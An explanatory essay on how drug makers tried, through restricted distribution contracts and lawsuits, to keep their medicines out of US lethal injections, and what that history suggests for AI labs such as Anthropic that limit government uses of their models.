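# What drug makers' execution boycotts teach about AI labs restricting government use

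## How executions came to depend on drug companies, and why AI labs are compared with them

In an execution boycott, a company refuses to supply a product for executions but keeps selling it for other uses. The main examples come from the United States, where most executions since the 1980s have used injections of ordinary hospital medicines. From 2011 on, the makers of those medicines tried to keep them out of executions. By 2016, every maker with approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, had some restriction in place, but executions continued.

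Frontier AI labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, face a related problem. Some of them sell to governments but rule out certain uses, and in 2026 one of them, Anthropic, fell out with the US Department of War (the new name of the Department of Defense) over two such limits. Their position differs from the drug makers' because an AI model is usually a service that the lab keeps providing, whereas a drug is a physical good that leaves the maker's hands when it is sold. But drug makers have been trying for longer to bar a government from one use of a product, and much of their experience has been discouraging.

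### The protocol from Oklahoma

A prison can keep a gallows or an electric chair for decades, but each lethal injection uses up drugs, and stored drugs expire. American states came to depend on a supply of these drugs quickly and without much study. In 1976 the Supreme Court allowed executions to resume after a nine-year pause, and Oklahoma, whose electric chair was broken, wanted a cheaper and more humane method. According to Human Rights Watch's *Development of Lethal Injection Protocols*, state legislator Bill Wiseman asked the Oklahoma Medical Association for help, but it refused on ethical grounds. He then went to the state's medical examiner, Jay Chapman, who had no experience in the matter but dictated a formula in Wiseman's office: a saline drip in the arm, and into it an ultra-short-acting barbiturate together with a chemical paralytic. The head of anaesthesiology at the state's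 medical school approved the wording in a brief letter, and the legislature passed it almost word for word in 1977.

The statute named two kinds of drug. Chapman added a third, potassium chloride, when he wrote the prison service's detailed procedure, or protocol. He answered "Why not?" when Human Rights Watch later asked him why he had added it.

The protocol begins with sodium thiopental, a fast-acting barbiturate that brings on a deep, coma-like unconsciousness. Pancuronium bromide then paralyses the muscles, including the diaphragm, so that breathing stops. Finally, potassium chloride stops the heart by disrupting the electrical signals that make it contract. Lain (2025) explains in *Lethal Injection Is Not Based on Science* that Chapman meant each dose to be enough to kill by itself. Thiopental was also meant to keep the prisoner from feeling the effects of the other two drugs.

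That additional role made thiopental the drug prisons could least do without. In *Baze v. Rees* (2008), in which the US Supreme Court upheld Kentucky's three-drug protocol, nobody disputed that without a proper dose of thiopental the prisoner would face an unacceptable risk of suffocation and pain. Kentucky argued that pancuronium preserved some dignity by preventing convulsions, and that it hastened death. The prisoners objected that it would also suppress movements that might show witnesses the thiopental had failed.

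Texas passed its own law a day after Oklahoma and in 1982 became the first state to execute a prisoner by injection. *Lethal Injection Chaos Post-Baze* (Denno, 2014) counts thirty-nine states that had adopted the method by 2009. Most of them copied their protocols from other states. Human Rights Watch found that Tennessee's committee had no medical members and took its protocol from Indiana and Texas, and Pennsylvania followed the Texas version "almost to a T". By 2008 at least 30 of the 36 states with lethal injection used the same three drugs, so they all needed thiopental, which eventually had only one American manufacturer.

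States could buy execution machinery from a specialist, Fred Leuchter, who was the country's only supplier of execution equipment from 1979 to 1990 and sold an injection machine to seventeen states. The drugs, however, came from companies that made them for patients. Zivot (2015) describes thiopental as a standard general anaesthetic, and Lain notes that the FDA had approved all three drugs for medical uses, but not for execution. Doctors had objected to using medicine for executions long before. Denno writes that a New York commission considered lethal injection in 1888 and rejected it because doctors believed the public would begin to link medicine with death.

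### From three drugs to one

A lawsuit, rather than a drug shortage, led to the first departure from the Oklahoma protocol. Ohio's statute required a quick and painless death, and in June 2008 an Ohio court held that pancuronium and potassium chloride created a needless risk of an agonising death. It ordered the state to use a single anaesthetic. Ohio carried out the first one-drug execution on December 8, 2009, with thiopental. Denno counted eleven states that had adopted, or at least allowed, a one-drug method by 2013. Prison officials hoped the change would reduce litigation over pancuronium, the paralytic, and one drug was also easier to obtain than three.

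States turned to pentobarbital, another barbiturate, because thiopental ran short. The shortage became permanent in January 2011, when Hospira, the only American maker of thiopental, left the market. Doctors use pentobarbital mostly as a sedative or to control convulsions. Oklahoma used it as the first of three drugs in an execution in December 2010, and Ohio used it alone the following March. An overdose of pentobarbital alone kills by shutting down the central nervous system, a process that Jonathan Groner, a professor of surgery quoted by Connecticut Public (2019), likened to other barbiturate overdoses. The single-drug method omits the paralytic and the potassium chloride, so there is no danger that a prisoner who looks calm is awake and in agony from those drugs.

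Denno found that thirteen states switched from thiopental to pentobarbital in 2011 alone, and the US Supreme Court's *Glossip v. Gross* (2015), a case about Oklahoma's drugs, cites a report that all 43 executions of 2012 used pentobarbital. States could switch this quickly because their laws left the choice of drug largely to prison officials, who could choose another when a company withheld one. According to Human Rights Watch, as of 2006 no statute set a dose, thirteen required only a substance or substances in a quantity sufficient to cause death, and seven specified nothing beyond lethal injection. Fifteen others followed Oklahoma's wording, which allowed a "similar drug" in place of the ultra-short-acting barbiturate.

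Both methods are still in use. Scribner (2026), in *Christa Pike's failed execution puts lethal injection in focus*, describes one that uses a single drug, commonly pentobarbital, and another that uses a sedative or anaesthetic, a paralytic and a drug that stops the heart. Lethal injection accounts for about 89% of the 1,683 executions since 1976. Doubts about pentobarbital have grown. A Justice Department review under President Biden raised concerns that it causes suffering, though the department under President Trump has since reauthorised it for federal executions. In Tennessee, Christa Pike survived two rounds of injections on September 30, 2026, and the governor halted executions.

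### Small customers at the end of a long chain

Executions use very little of any medicine. In 2005 American prisons carried out sixty, all by injection. When the pharmacy director at Louisiana's state penitentiary asked other states about their methods in 1990, Texas used 5 grams of thiopental and every other state he had spoken to used 2. Even at the Texas dose, sixty executions would take 300 grams. A surgical patient needs a few hundred milligrams for anesthesia, so a year's executions would have used about as much thiopental as a thousand operations. Spare doses and expired stock would raise the figure without changing its order of magnitude.

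A drug company that refuses to supply prisons loses almost no sales, but orders this small are also very hard to notice.

Sales to prisons are even harder for a drug maker to notice because medicines usually pass through other companies first. A maker typically sells in bulk to wholesalers, which stock many makers' products and resell them to hospitals, pharmacies and public bodies. The wholesaler fills orders by product and quantity and has no particular reason to ask what a drug is for. A pharmacy or hospital may pass stock on again. The maker knows what it shipped to the wholesaler but may not know where each box ended up, and its contract with the wholesaler does not by itself bind a prison two or three sales later.

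Even a full list of buyers would not show a drug maker which orders were for executions, because prisons also buy drugs to treat sick inmates. They run pharmacies for this purpose, which is why a Texas prison pharmacist had thiopental within reach. An order for pentobarbital may be for a prisoner with seizures. Cutting prisons off entirely would deny medicine to patients, so a maker that wanted to keep treating them would need some way to tell medical orders from execution orders.

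### What an AI lab sells

The AI models these labs make are very large computer programs that have learned from text and other data to answer questions, write software, analyse documents and carry out tasks. Customers usually send requests over a network to computers that the lab or a cloud company runs, rather than receiving the program itself. They pay by subscription or by the amount they use. Open-weight models are different because anyone may download their trained parameters and run them without the developer's involvement.

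AI labs give customers access to a model under a usage policy, a set of contractual rules on what they may do with it. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) calls usage restrictions on technology extremely common and gives as examples limits on the countries or industries that may use a product, or on its use by children. Fortune's *In its fight with the Pentagon Anthropic confronts one of the biggest* (2026) reported that Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon barred mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. A lab can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which builds part of the restriction into the product. Drug makers cannot do this, because a drug such as thiopental has the same effect on a surgical patient and a condemned prisoner.

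AI labs also reach government users through intermediaries. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense in July 2025, but its model reached classified military networks through partnerships with Palantir, which supplies data software to the government, according to the Internet Governance Project's *What everyone is missing about Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026). Palantir is a little like a drug wholesaler, except that it builds the model into its own systems. The contract was also large, whereas prisons buying execution drugs were commercially negligible customers for drug makers.

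Drug makers and AI labs are compared because both have had to face the question of whether a producer can sell to a government, or into a market the government buys from, and still bar one use. In both cases the disputed use may be lawful. The Supreme Court had upheld lethal injection before the drug makers began to restrict supply, and the Pentagon pressed four leading labs to accept use of their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Such a restriction matters only where the law would otherwise permit the use, which is why governments resent it. Pham, in *The Government's Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement*, expects more such clashes between companies that want to set limits and a government that sees the limits as a threat to its capabilities.

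People also disagree about whether companies should have this power. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's red lines are no substitute for public law* calls the practice "reverse regulation", in which private firms set the terms on which public institutions may use a critical technology. It accepts that such terms are generally legal and common, but objects when they decide basic questions of privacy and national security. Chatham House is less concerned about the principle, because a buyer who dislikes the terms can look for another seller. That argument works only if there is another seller, in which case the restriction may not achieve much.

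### Detect, stop, substitute

Producers have tried many measures, from order forms to lawsuits, and three tests make it possible to compare them.

The test of detection is whether the producer learns of the barred use in time to act. A drug maker that learns from a newspaper which drug killed a prisoner can do nothing about that execution, though it may be able to trace the supplier before the next one. A producer may also know who the customer is without knowing what the product is used for. An AI lab might see every request that an intelligence agency sends and still be unable to tell whether a summary of a thousand messages is for a foreign investigation or for surveillance of the agency's own citizens.

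Once a producer knows about the use, it needs the practical power to stop it by refusing a shipment, recovering a drug or cutting off access to a model. A contract clause that forbids the use gives the producer grounds to sue, but a court may act too late or decline to act.

The remaining test is whether the government can get a substitute, which might be the same product from another source, a different product that does the job, or a different method. The answer is seldom a plain yes or no, because substitutes differ in price, delay and quality. Pentobarbital replaced thiopental within about two years, and executions continued. Whether the withdrawal of thiopental failed depends on what the producer wanted. A company can keep its own product out of executions without reducing their number, but to prevent executions it needs the government to run out of substitutes as well.

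An AI lab should be better able than a drug maker to stop a customer from using its product. After selling a vial, a drug maker can do little to control its use except threaten not to sell more. A lab that runs its model on its own computers can close an account the same day. This advantage shrinks when the model runs on a classified network that the lab cannot see into or switch off. It disappears with an open-weight model, which the user can copy without limit and which does not expire as pentobarbital does.

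## Contracts that restrict who may buy: from Lundbeck in 2011 to Pfizer in 2016

A drug maker has the most control over a drug before selling it, so the companies that objected to executions concentrated on choosing their buyers. Their usual method was restricted distribution: selling only through chosen wholesalers and to buyers who agreed in writing not to use or resell the product for a barred purpose. According to The Marshall Project's *Controlled Substances* (2015), drug companies had already used such controls for years to prevent contamination and counterfeiting, and to keep drugs that cause birth defects away from pregnant women. Lundbeck, a Danish company, seems to have been the first to use them to keep a drug out of executions.

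### Lundbeck checks every order

Lundbeck acquired Nembutal, a brand of injectable pentobarbital, when it bought the American company Ovation in 2009 for its newer drugs, Fox News reported. When states began using Nembutal in place of thiopental, Lundbeck asked them to stop. It warned Georgia that pentobarbital was not meant for executions, but Georgia used it to execute Roy Blankenship in June 2011, according to The Intercept's *Pfizer’s Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs*. Letters to officials in sixteen states also had no effect, the Center for Public Integrity found.

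Lundbeck kept Nembutal on the market, although it brought in less than one percent of the company's sales, because doctors need it for life-threatening epileptic seizures. On July 1, 2011, the company announced a new way of selling the drug. Hands Off Cain's *Lundbeck overhauls pentobarbital distribution program to restrict misuse* (2011) reproduces the terms.

Several distributors had handled the drug until then. Under the new programme, Lundbeck sold it directly to hospitals and treatment centres, and a single distributor, Cardinal Health, delivered it, an arrangement known in the trade as drop shipping. Pharmaceutical Processing World's *States* (2011) reported that drug makers shipped about 9 percent of their products this way, typically expensive cancer treatments and drugs that are hard to make or in low demand.

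Lundbeck now reviewed each order before clearing the drug for shipping, and refused orders from prisons in states that were carrying out executions. Every other buyer had to sign a form before receiving any Nembutal. The buyer declared that the drug was for its own use, promised not to pass it on without Lundbeck's written permission, and agreed not to make it available for executions. Lundbeck would stop supplying any buyer that broke these promises.

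The form gave Lundbeck a promise from the hospital using the drug, which an ordinary contract with a wholesaler does not. Lundbeck's rule on prisons was cruder because it refused orders based on the prison's address, so it also turned away a Texas prison's orders for medical use.

Lundbeck's chief executive, Ulf Wiinberg, admitted that the company could not make guarantees, because it had never sold the drug directly to prisons, which had been getting it from someone else. But Dan Steiber, a pharmacy consultant quoted in Pharmaceutical Processing World, said the system protected the company by letting it prove that it had done everything it could. That is an easier aim to achieve than keeping the drug out of executions.

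### What happened when Lundbeck sold the drug

Lundbeck had already planned to sell Nembutal but delayed the sale until it had restricted who could buy the drug. In December 2011 Akorn, a drug maker in Illinois, bought Nembutal and two other hospital medicines through a subsidiary. Lundbeck said Akorn would continue the restrictions, according to The Pharma Letter's *Lundbeck divests three branded injectables to Akorn* (2011). The contract, which Akorn filed with the US securities regulator, set an end date for that promise.

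Clause 8.12 of Akorn's *Asset Sale and Purchase Agreement* (2011) allowed Akorn, the buyer, to sell Nembutal only according to Lundbeck's distribution plan "until the entry of the first Nembutal Generic Entrant", meaning another company's FDA-approved equivalent. The restriction was presumably set to end then for commercial reasons. Once a competitor sold the same drug without conditions, prisons could buy it there, while Akorn would still have the trouble of checking orders.

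The clause seems to have lasted about five years. In May 2016 the Anchorage Daily News (2016) still described Akorn as the only approved maker of pentobarbital. NDCList's *Pentobarbital Sodium Injection, Solution* gives April 19, 2017 as the date Sagent Pharmaceuticals began selling a generic version, so the obligation had lapsed by then at the latest. After that Akorn could keep or drop the restriction, until it filed for bankruptcy and shut down in February 2023 (California State Board of Pharmacy, 2023).

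While the clause was in force, only Lundbeck could enforce it. The contract gave no rights to third parties, so neither a prisoner nor a campaign group could have used it to sue Akorn for supplying a prison. Lundbeck could have asked a court to make Akorn comply, or claimed compensation for its losses. But Lundbeck no longer sold the drug, so it is hard to see what those losses would have been, apart from damage to its reputation.

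Lundbeck did put some of its own money at risk. Akorn agreed to pay $45 million for the three medicines and another $15 million later, but Lundbeck had to make up the difference if their combined gross sales over the first three years fell below $45 million. Lundbeck could therefore have to pay Akorn if the restriction reduced sales too much.

The sale contract restricted only Nembutal. For more than three years Akorn sold it under Lundbeck's rules but had no comparable policy for midazolam, a sedative that several states had begun to use as the first drug in three-drug executions. In early 2015 Akorn learned by chance that Alabama planned to use the company's midazolam in executions, from court documents uncovered by a local newspaper.

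### Trusted wholesalers

Most companies chose a simpler scheme than Lundbeck's. They sold the drug only to a group of trusted wholesalers, who promised not to sell it to prisons or to other wholesalers. This is easier to run for a common drug like midazolam, which doctors give before many kinds of surgery. If the maker had to approve every hospital's order, it would soon delay operations.

Par Pharmaceuticals adopted the scheme in May 2014, after Indiana announced that it would use Par's surgical anaesthetic Brevital. The company rewrote its contracts with all its wholesalers to bar them from selling Brevital to prisons, or to any other wholesaler or distributor that might resell it to prisons.

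Akorn followed in March 2015 with a policy on midazolam and hydromorphone, an opioid painkiller. Akorn (2015) said it would accept no direct orders from prisons for any product. Prisons could still buy its other medicines for patients through approved wholesalers, which had to use their "best efforts" to keep midazolam and hydromorphone out of prisons. That is a weaker promise than Par's, since a wholesaler that ships to a prison by mistake can argue that it tried.

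Par and Akorn acted only after a state had picked their drug. Hikma, a British company, had been even slower to find out. Its subsidiary sold Arkansas's prison service 100 grams of phenobarbital, a barbiturate that no state had used in an execution. A spokesman told the Death Penalty Information Center, a research group in Washington, that the order had come in with the prison hospital's regular requests and had not seemed suspicious. Arkansas had enough for eight executions by the time the subsidiary closed the account.

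### Pfizer's terms

Pfizer's announcement of May 13, 2016 covered seven drugs. Two of them, pancuronium bromide and potassium chloride, came from the old Oklahoma protocol. The others were two more paralytics (rocuronium bromide and vecuronium bromide), midazolam, hydromorphone and the anaesthetic propofol. By November 2017 Pfizer had added six more, including fentanyl and diazepam, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Pfizer demands return of drugs set for use in US lethal injections* (2017).

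Under the terms quoted by the public broadcaster GBH, Pfizer would sell the seven drugs only to a select group of wholesalers, distributors and direct purchasers, on condition that they did not resell them to prisons for use in lethal injections. Government buyers had to certify that they were buying the drugs for their own use, would not pass them to anyone else, and would use them only for "medically prescribed patient care" and not for any penal purpose. In its statement, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2016), Pfizer promised to monitor distribution and to act when it found a breach.

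A prison could therefore still buy Pfizer's midazolam for a patient, which Par's and Akorn's rules would not have allowed for their restricted drugs. This helps sick prisoners, but Pfizer has to trust what the prison says it will do with the drug.

Lundbeck had taken Nembutal out of the normal wholesale trade so that it could see each hospital's order. Pfizer instead kept its drugs in that trade and made the wholesalers responsible for restricting sales. In a notice to hospitals five years later, Pfizer (2021) treated "Prison Restricted products" as an ordinary sales category. It shipped them only to wholesalers and distributors, so hospitals had to order from those companies.

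Newspapers treated the announcement as a turning point, but The Intercept pointed out that Pfizer had never been known to supply execution drugs. It had acquired the products when it bought Hospira in 2015. Hospira had tried for years, without success, to keep its drugs out of prisons, and already had distribution controls on some of them. Pfizer, however, had a much larger range of medicines than Hospira to withhold from a wholesaler that broke the rules.

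The announcement also made little difference to states that used pentobarbital alone, since Pfizer did not make it. Texas, which got its pentobarbital from a compounding pharmacy, expected no effect on its executions.

### One vial, from factory to prison

Suppose a drug maker sells a vial of midazolam to a wholesaler without restrictions. The wholesaler may sell it to a smaller wholesaler, which sells it to a prison pharmacy along with antibiotics and bandages. Months later, someone takes the vial from the shelf for an execution. None of the sellers had a reason to refuse the sale. The maker has an invoice for the first sale, but it may not learn where the vial went unless the state or a court names it as the manufacturer.

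Under Pfizer's terms, a prison service that wants the same vial for an execution can try several ways to get it. The table is based on the terms Pfizer announced, and its last column lists the evidence those terms would produce.

| Attempt to get the vial | Who refuses | Evidence Pfizer has |
|---|---|---|
| A wholesaler outside the chosen group orders it from Pfizer, hoping to resell it to the prison | Pfizer | The order and its list of approved buyers |
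| The prison asks an approved wholesaler for it and admits that it is for an execution | The wholesaler | The wholesaler's agreement not to resell for executions |
| The prison says that it is for patients but will not certify this | The wholesaler, or Pfizer if the prison orders directly | The missing certificate |
| The prison asks a state hospital to hand over one of its vials | The hospital | The hospital's certificate of own use |
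| The prison certifies that it is for patients, receives it and uses it in an execution | Nobody | The prison's false certificate |

Pfizer itself can refuse only buyers who order from it directly, including prisons. For later sales, it depends on wholesalers and hospitals to refuse on its behalf. Wholesalers have a strong reason to do so. According to Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States*, Robert Dunham, who then headed the Death Penalty Information Center, told reporters that a distributor that broke its contract could face a breach-of-contract claim and lose the right to sell any of Pfizer's medicines. In 2011 Ohio was paying $2,158 for the pentobarbital in one execution. No sensible wholesaler would knowingly risk losing all of Pfizer's products for a sale of that size.

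Hospitals have less at stake. Under the announced terms, Lundbeck required a signed form from every buyer, whereas Pfizer required a certificate from government buyers. A private hospital that gave a prison a few vials as a favour would therefore not necessarily have broken any promise to Pfizer.

The false certificate on the last route does not prevent the execution, but it lets Pfizer argue in court that the prison obtained the drug by deceit. Without it, Pfizer could complain only that a customer had used a lawful product in a way it disliked.

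### What the terms miss

New contract terms do not apply to stock that a company has already sold. When Lundbeck announced its programme, Ohio had 40 grams of pentobarbital, enough for the seven executions it had scheduled through the following February, and Texas had enough for eight more. Hospira's restricted drugs had a shelf life of over a year, and the company cited old stock as one reason it could not guarantee that prisons would not get them. The last of the pentobarbital that states had bought before July 2011 was due to expire by 2013, so old stock delayed the effect of the restrictions by about two years, provided that states found no new supply.

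A lie is harder to deal with because it can work more than once. The certificate is about future use, which Pfizer has no one inside the prison to check. Pfizer's promise to monitor distribution may help it notice a prison that suddenly orders ten times its usual amount of midazolam. But one execution takes few vials, and secrecy laws in many states hide the supplier's name, so a company may never learn that it was deceived. A prison can also avoid lying to the maker by asking for the drug from a pharmacy or hospital that does not know what it is for.

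Wholesalers make mistakes as well. Their staff have to enter each restriction in a sales system that handles thousands of products, and if a clerk fails to block a prison's account, the order goes through. The threat of losing Pfizer's business gives wholesalers a reason to set up good checks, but it doesn't help to recover a vial that has left the warehouse. Drugs also pass between resellers outside the maker's approved channels, in what is known as the grey market. Pfizer's terms for wholesalers require its authorised distributors to buy its products directly from the company. That rule helps to keep counterfeits out of the approved channels, but it does not by itself stop genuine vials from leaking out of them.

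A contract binds only the companies that sign it. Compounding pharmacies and other manufacturers of the same generic drugs were not bound by Pfizer's contracts, so the number of makers with restrictions mattered more than how strict any one company's terms were. When Pfizer joined, Dyer (2016) reported in *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* that all 25 FDA-approved makers of potential execution drugs had declared their opposition. Reprieve, a London human rights group that had advised many of the companies, put the number of firms that had taken action at more than 25.

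The count is less reliable than it sounds, because a company can oppose executions without controlling sales, and a statement of principle doesn't bind wholesalers. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Lethal Injection* also lists statements that companies published after 2016. AuroMedics announced distribution controls in July 2017, and Alvogen said in June 2018 that it no longer sold directly to prisons. Some of these companies may have entered the market late or had restrictions before they published them. Baxter, for example, called its objection longstanding in a May 2017 statement. But Arkansas had already obtained midazolam made by Athenex when that company published its objection in November 2017.

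## When restricted drugs reached prisons anyway: returns and lawsuits

Between 2012 and 2018, prisons in Missouri, Arkansas, Nevada and Nebraska obtained drugs whose makers did not want them used in executions. Missouri eventually returned some of its supply. In the other three states, companies went to court, and one company stopped an execution.

### Twenty vials in Missouri

American hospitals use propofol more than any other anaesthetic, and in 2013 nearly 90 percent of their supply came from Europe. Missouri planned to be the first state to use it in an execution. The leading maker, the German company Fresenius Kabi, feared that the European Union would respond by limiting exports, which could leave hospitals short. KBIA (2013) reported that in August 2012 Fresenius Kabi cut its US propofol distributors to 14 and barred them from selling to prison services.

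A month later a Louisiana wholesaler, Morris & Dickson, mistakenly sent Missouri's prison service a carton of 20 vials of propofol. Fresenius Kabi knew about the sale by November 1, when it stopped shipping the drug to the wholesaler. It resumed shipments in mid-March 2013, according to CHEManager (2013). Morris & Dickson served more than 600 medical facilities, as The Missouri Times' *Mystery behind Missouri's execution drugs* noted, and could not supply them with propofol during those months.

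On November 2, Dale Kelley, an executive at the wholesaler, emailed Missouri's prisons director, George Lombardi, to ask for the carton back. Kelley blamed a "system failure" and admitted that the shipment broke the company's agreement with Fresenius Kabi, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Mo. returning execution drug year after demand from distributor*. In a passage that Corrections1 quoted, he wrote "Please — Please — Please HELP" and warned that one carton was going to affect thousands of Americans. Missouri kept the vials for another eleven months.

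Fresenius Kabi punished the breach as a maker with restricted distribution is supposed to, which gave other wholesalers a reason to follow its restrictions. But the punishment fell on Morris & Dickson and its hospitals, which could not get the vials back, while the prison service that held the vials lost nothing.

Missouri agreed to return the propofol only after the emails became public. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had requested records about the state's propofol, and it sued on October 4, 2013 because the prison service had not handed them over, according to ACLU of Missouri's *Abdullah v. Missouri Department of Corrections (propofol)*. The first documents came out on October 8. The next day, the Missouri Department of Corrections (2013) announced that it was returning the drug, which it said fulfilled a request Morris & Dickson had made the year before.

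The timing suggests that publicity achieved what Kelley's pleas had not, and a judge's later finding supports this. According to the ACLU of Missouri, Patricia Joyce, who heard the records case, found that the prison service had withheld the documents because it expected their release to lead to the loss of the propofol, a forced change of protocol, a halted execution and bad press.

After the return, Missouri still had other propofol and planned to use it on October 23, according to News Tribune's *Missouri sending back some propofol to distributor*. Fresenius Kabi kept objecting, even to the use of propofol made in the United States. Its spokesman, Matt Kuhn, said European rules on export bans did not distinguish between sources of a drug, so an execution with a competitor's product could cause the same shortage. Missouri eventually gave up on propofol and turned to a compounding pharmacy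 in Oklahoma, as Prison Legal News' *Missouri has difficulty retaining provider execution drugs* reports. The threat to hospitals probably influenced that decision more than the loss of 20 vials, since the state could have used its other stock.

### Arkansas keeps the drug and the refund

In 2016 McKesson, the largest drug wholesaler in the United States, sold Arkansas's prison service ten boxes of vecuronium bromide, a paralytic. Pfizer, which made the drug, did not allow its use in executions. Rory Griffin, the prison service's deputy director, arranged the purchase with a McKesson salesman, Tim Jenkins, and later admitted in court that he had deliberately avoided a paper trail. Jenkins had kept their text messages, though Griffin had not, and testified that Griffin never told him the drug was for lethal injections, FindLaw reported.

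McKesson (2017) said that Arkansas had ordered the vecuronium as if for the prison health facility. McKesson asked for the drug back after discovering that it was meant for executions, though it did not explain in its public statements how it found out. The prison service agreed to return the drug. McKesson refunded the full price and then asked several more times for the boxes, but the prison service never sent them back.

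By April 2017, the state was rushing to use another of its execution drugs before it expired at the end of the month. Governor Asa Hutchinson had scheduled eight executions in 11 days. McKesson sued, and according to YubaNet (2017), this was the first time a private company had gone directly to court to stop the misuse of a medicine in executions.

McKesson mainly claimed that Arkansas had obtained the sale by deception. When a buyer lies to get goods, the seller can usually ask a court to undo the sale, so that the buyer returns the goods and the seller refunds the money. McKesson had already refunded the money. It also asked the court to undo the sale on the ground of mistake, which does not require proof that anyone lied. It brought a separate claim for replevin, which asks a court to order the return of specific property that someone is wrongfully keeping. McKesson also argued that Arkansas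 had unjustly enriched itself and had taken private property.

On April 14 a judge in Little Rock granted McKesson's request for a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until the court can hold a full hearing. McKesson withdrew the request the next day, after another court halted all the planned executions. The Arkansas Supreme Court threw out the order anyway, and later barred the judge from all death penalty cases.

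McKesson filed again on April 18 and got a new judge, Alice Gray. The state's attorney general, Leslie Rutledge, argued that a ban on using the drug amounted to a stay of the executions, Arkansas Online's *Arkansas AG* reported. McKesson replied that it wanted only its own product back, and that Arkansas was free to use other drugs or methods. But Arkansas had no other vecuronium and nowhere to buy it. Gray sided with McKesson on April 19, but the state Supreme Court suspended her order within a day. Arkansas executed four men that month with McKesson's vecuronium.

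The lawsuit continued without an injunction. At a hearing in July, Arkansas relied partly on sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent. It also argued that the sale was complete. The state's lawyer, Jennifer Merritt, told Judge Gray that McKesson "made a mistake but cannot unwind the transaction", the Press Herald reported. Merritt added that McKesson had never asked what Arkansas would do with the drug. That defence is reasonable for a buyer who merely kept quiet, but poor for one who passed the order off as medical and then promised to return the goods.

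UALR Public Radio's *Arkansas Appealing Judge's Ruling On Execution Drug Lawsuit* (2017) reported that Gray let the case continue and the state appealed. The vecuronium expired on March 1, 2018, before a higher court could decide. Both sides then asked the state's Supreme Court to end the case, according to KASU's *Arkansas, company seek to dismiss case over execution drug* (2018), and the court did so in April.

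Much of the argument in between was about where to hold the trial. Arkansas wanted to move it out of Little Rock, and McKesson's lawyers replied that the state's officials "simply like their chances elsewhere". Justice Womack of the Arkansas Supreme Court complained in *State of Arkansas v. McKesson Medical-Surgical, Inc* (2018) that Gray had never ruled on moving the trial. No court reached a final decision on whether Arkansas had deceived McKesson.

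### Nevada buys from a wholesaler

McKesson had sold its drug directly to the state, but Alvogen, an American maker of generic medicines, had no dealings with Nevada beyond a letter. Alvogen began selling midazolam in August 2017. In April 2018 it wrote to states, saying that it objected to the use of its products in executions and wanted back any stock held for that purpose.

Nevada was preparing to execute Scott Dozier, who had given up his appeals and asked to die. The prison service's supply of diazepam, the sedative in its three-drug protocol, had expired. On May 9 and 10, the prison service ordered midazolam as a replacement from its usual medical supplier, the wholesaler Cardinal Health, and received Alvogen's version. When Linda Fox, who ran the prison pharmacy, learned of Alvogen's objections, she responded "Oh shit", according to court findings quoted by the Death Penalty Information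 Center (2018). She then asked the prisons director, James Dzurenda, whether to order more, because she was certain she would lose her supply once the press found out.

As in Missouri, the ACLU forced the state to release the information. Nevada published its new protocol on July 3 without naming the drugs' makers, and the ACLU of Nevada sued for the purchase records the same day. A judge almost immediately ordered the state to release them. According to Courthouse News, Alvogen learned from reporters on July 7 that Nevada planned to use the company's midazolam to kill Dozier. Alvogen sued on July 10 and asked the court to impound the drug. The next morning, hours before the scheduled execution, Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez barred Nevada from using it. The state had no other sedative that met the protocol, so a second judge suspended the execution warrant.

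Alvogen claimed that the midazolam was still its property because the company had sold it on terms that ruled out executions. It also accused Nevada of obtaining a controlled substance by subterfuge, which is a crime under state law. Private companies cannot prosecute crimes, so Alvogen tied this accusation to a 2007 statute that lets people sue anyone who unlawfully supplies drugs and causes damage by doing so. Legislators had passed the statute mainly so that the victim of a drunk teenager could sue the adult who had served the alcohol at a party. Gonzalez thought that Alvogen had a reasonable chance of winning on both claims.

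In its *Petition to Dissolve Stay of Execution Under NRS 176.492* (2018), the Nevada Attorney General's Office argued, fairly convincingly, that the 2007 statute did not apply to the state, because it covers a "person" and Nevada's legal definition of a person leaves out governments.

Nevada's answer on property matters more for other companies, because it would defeat almost any restriction a maker tries to enforce beyond its own customers. A seller of land can attach conditions that bind later buyers, but the common law generally does not allow this for goods. Nevada quoted the seventeenth-century jurist Edward Coke, who wrote that if a man sells a horse on condition that the buyer never resell it, the condition is void because the seller no longer has any interest in the horse.

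Nevada's best precedent concerned a medicine called Phenyo-Caffein, whose maker required buyers to promise not to resell it below a set price. A company further down the chain bought a large quantity and planned to sell it for less. It knew about the promise but had never made it. In 1901 the highest court of Massachusetts held that the maker could sue only those who had broken their own promises. Nevada said that it was in the same position as that later buyer and that Alvogen should take any complaint to Cardinal Health.

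The law often protects a good-faith buyer, one who pays for goods without knowing that anything is wrong with the sale. Gonzalez did not think Nevada qualified, because of what its officials knew from the April letters. Nevada countered that a buyer's good faith matters only when the seller's ownership is defective, for instance because the seller got the goods by fraud. Nobody had accused Cardinal Health of that.

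The older cases seem to favor Nevada in this argument. In a 1911 case that Nevada cited, a drug maker accused a buyer of getting its medicines by lying to wholesalers, and the US Supreme Court still refused to enforce the maker's terms. But both older cases involved price-fixing, which courts had separate reasons to dislike, and a maker that wants to keep a sedative out of executions is not trying to raise its price.

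Hikma, which made Nevada's fentanyl, and Sandoz, which made the paralytic cisatracurium, also joined the suit. After a week-long hearing, Gonzalez ruled on September 28, 2018, that the state had acted in bad faith and had obtained the midazolam by subterfuge. She extended the ban on using it. She also criticized how Nevada had acquired the other two drugs, but she refused to ban them because Hikma and Sandoz had not shown that they had sales controls in place with Cardinal Health when Nevada bought the drugs.

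Alvogen's own controls were weaker than this suggests. It did not restrict Cardinal Health in writing until May 28, nearly three weeks after Nevada's first order. One of its vice presidents conceded that before then he had only been under the "impression" that Cardinal Health was not selling midazolam to prisons. He also alleged that Nevada ordered more on May 29, which would be one day after the restriction began.

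Fifteen other states saw a danger to their own supplies and opposed the July order, according to Death Penalty Information Center's *Drugmaker sues Nebraska as 15 death penalty states oppose ruling* (2018). Nevada appealed, arguing that its law allows only six grounds for staying an execution and that a drug maker's lawsuit is not one of them.

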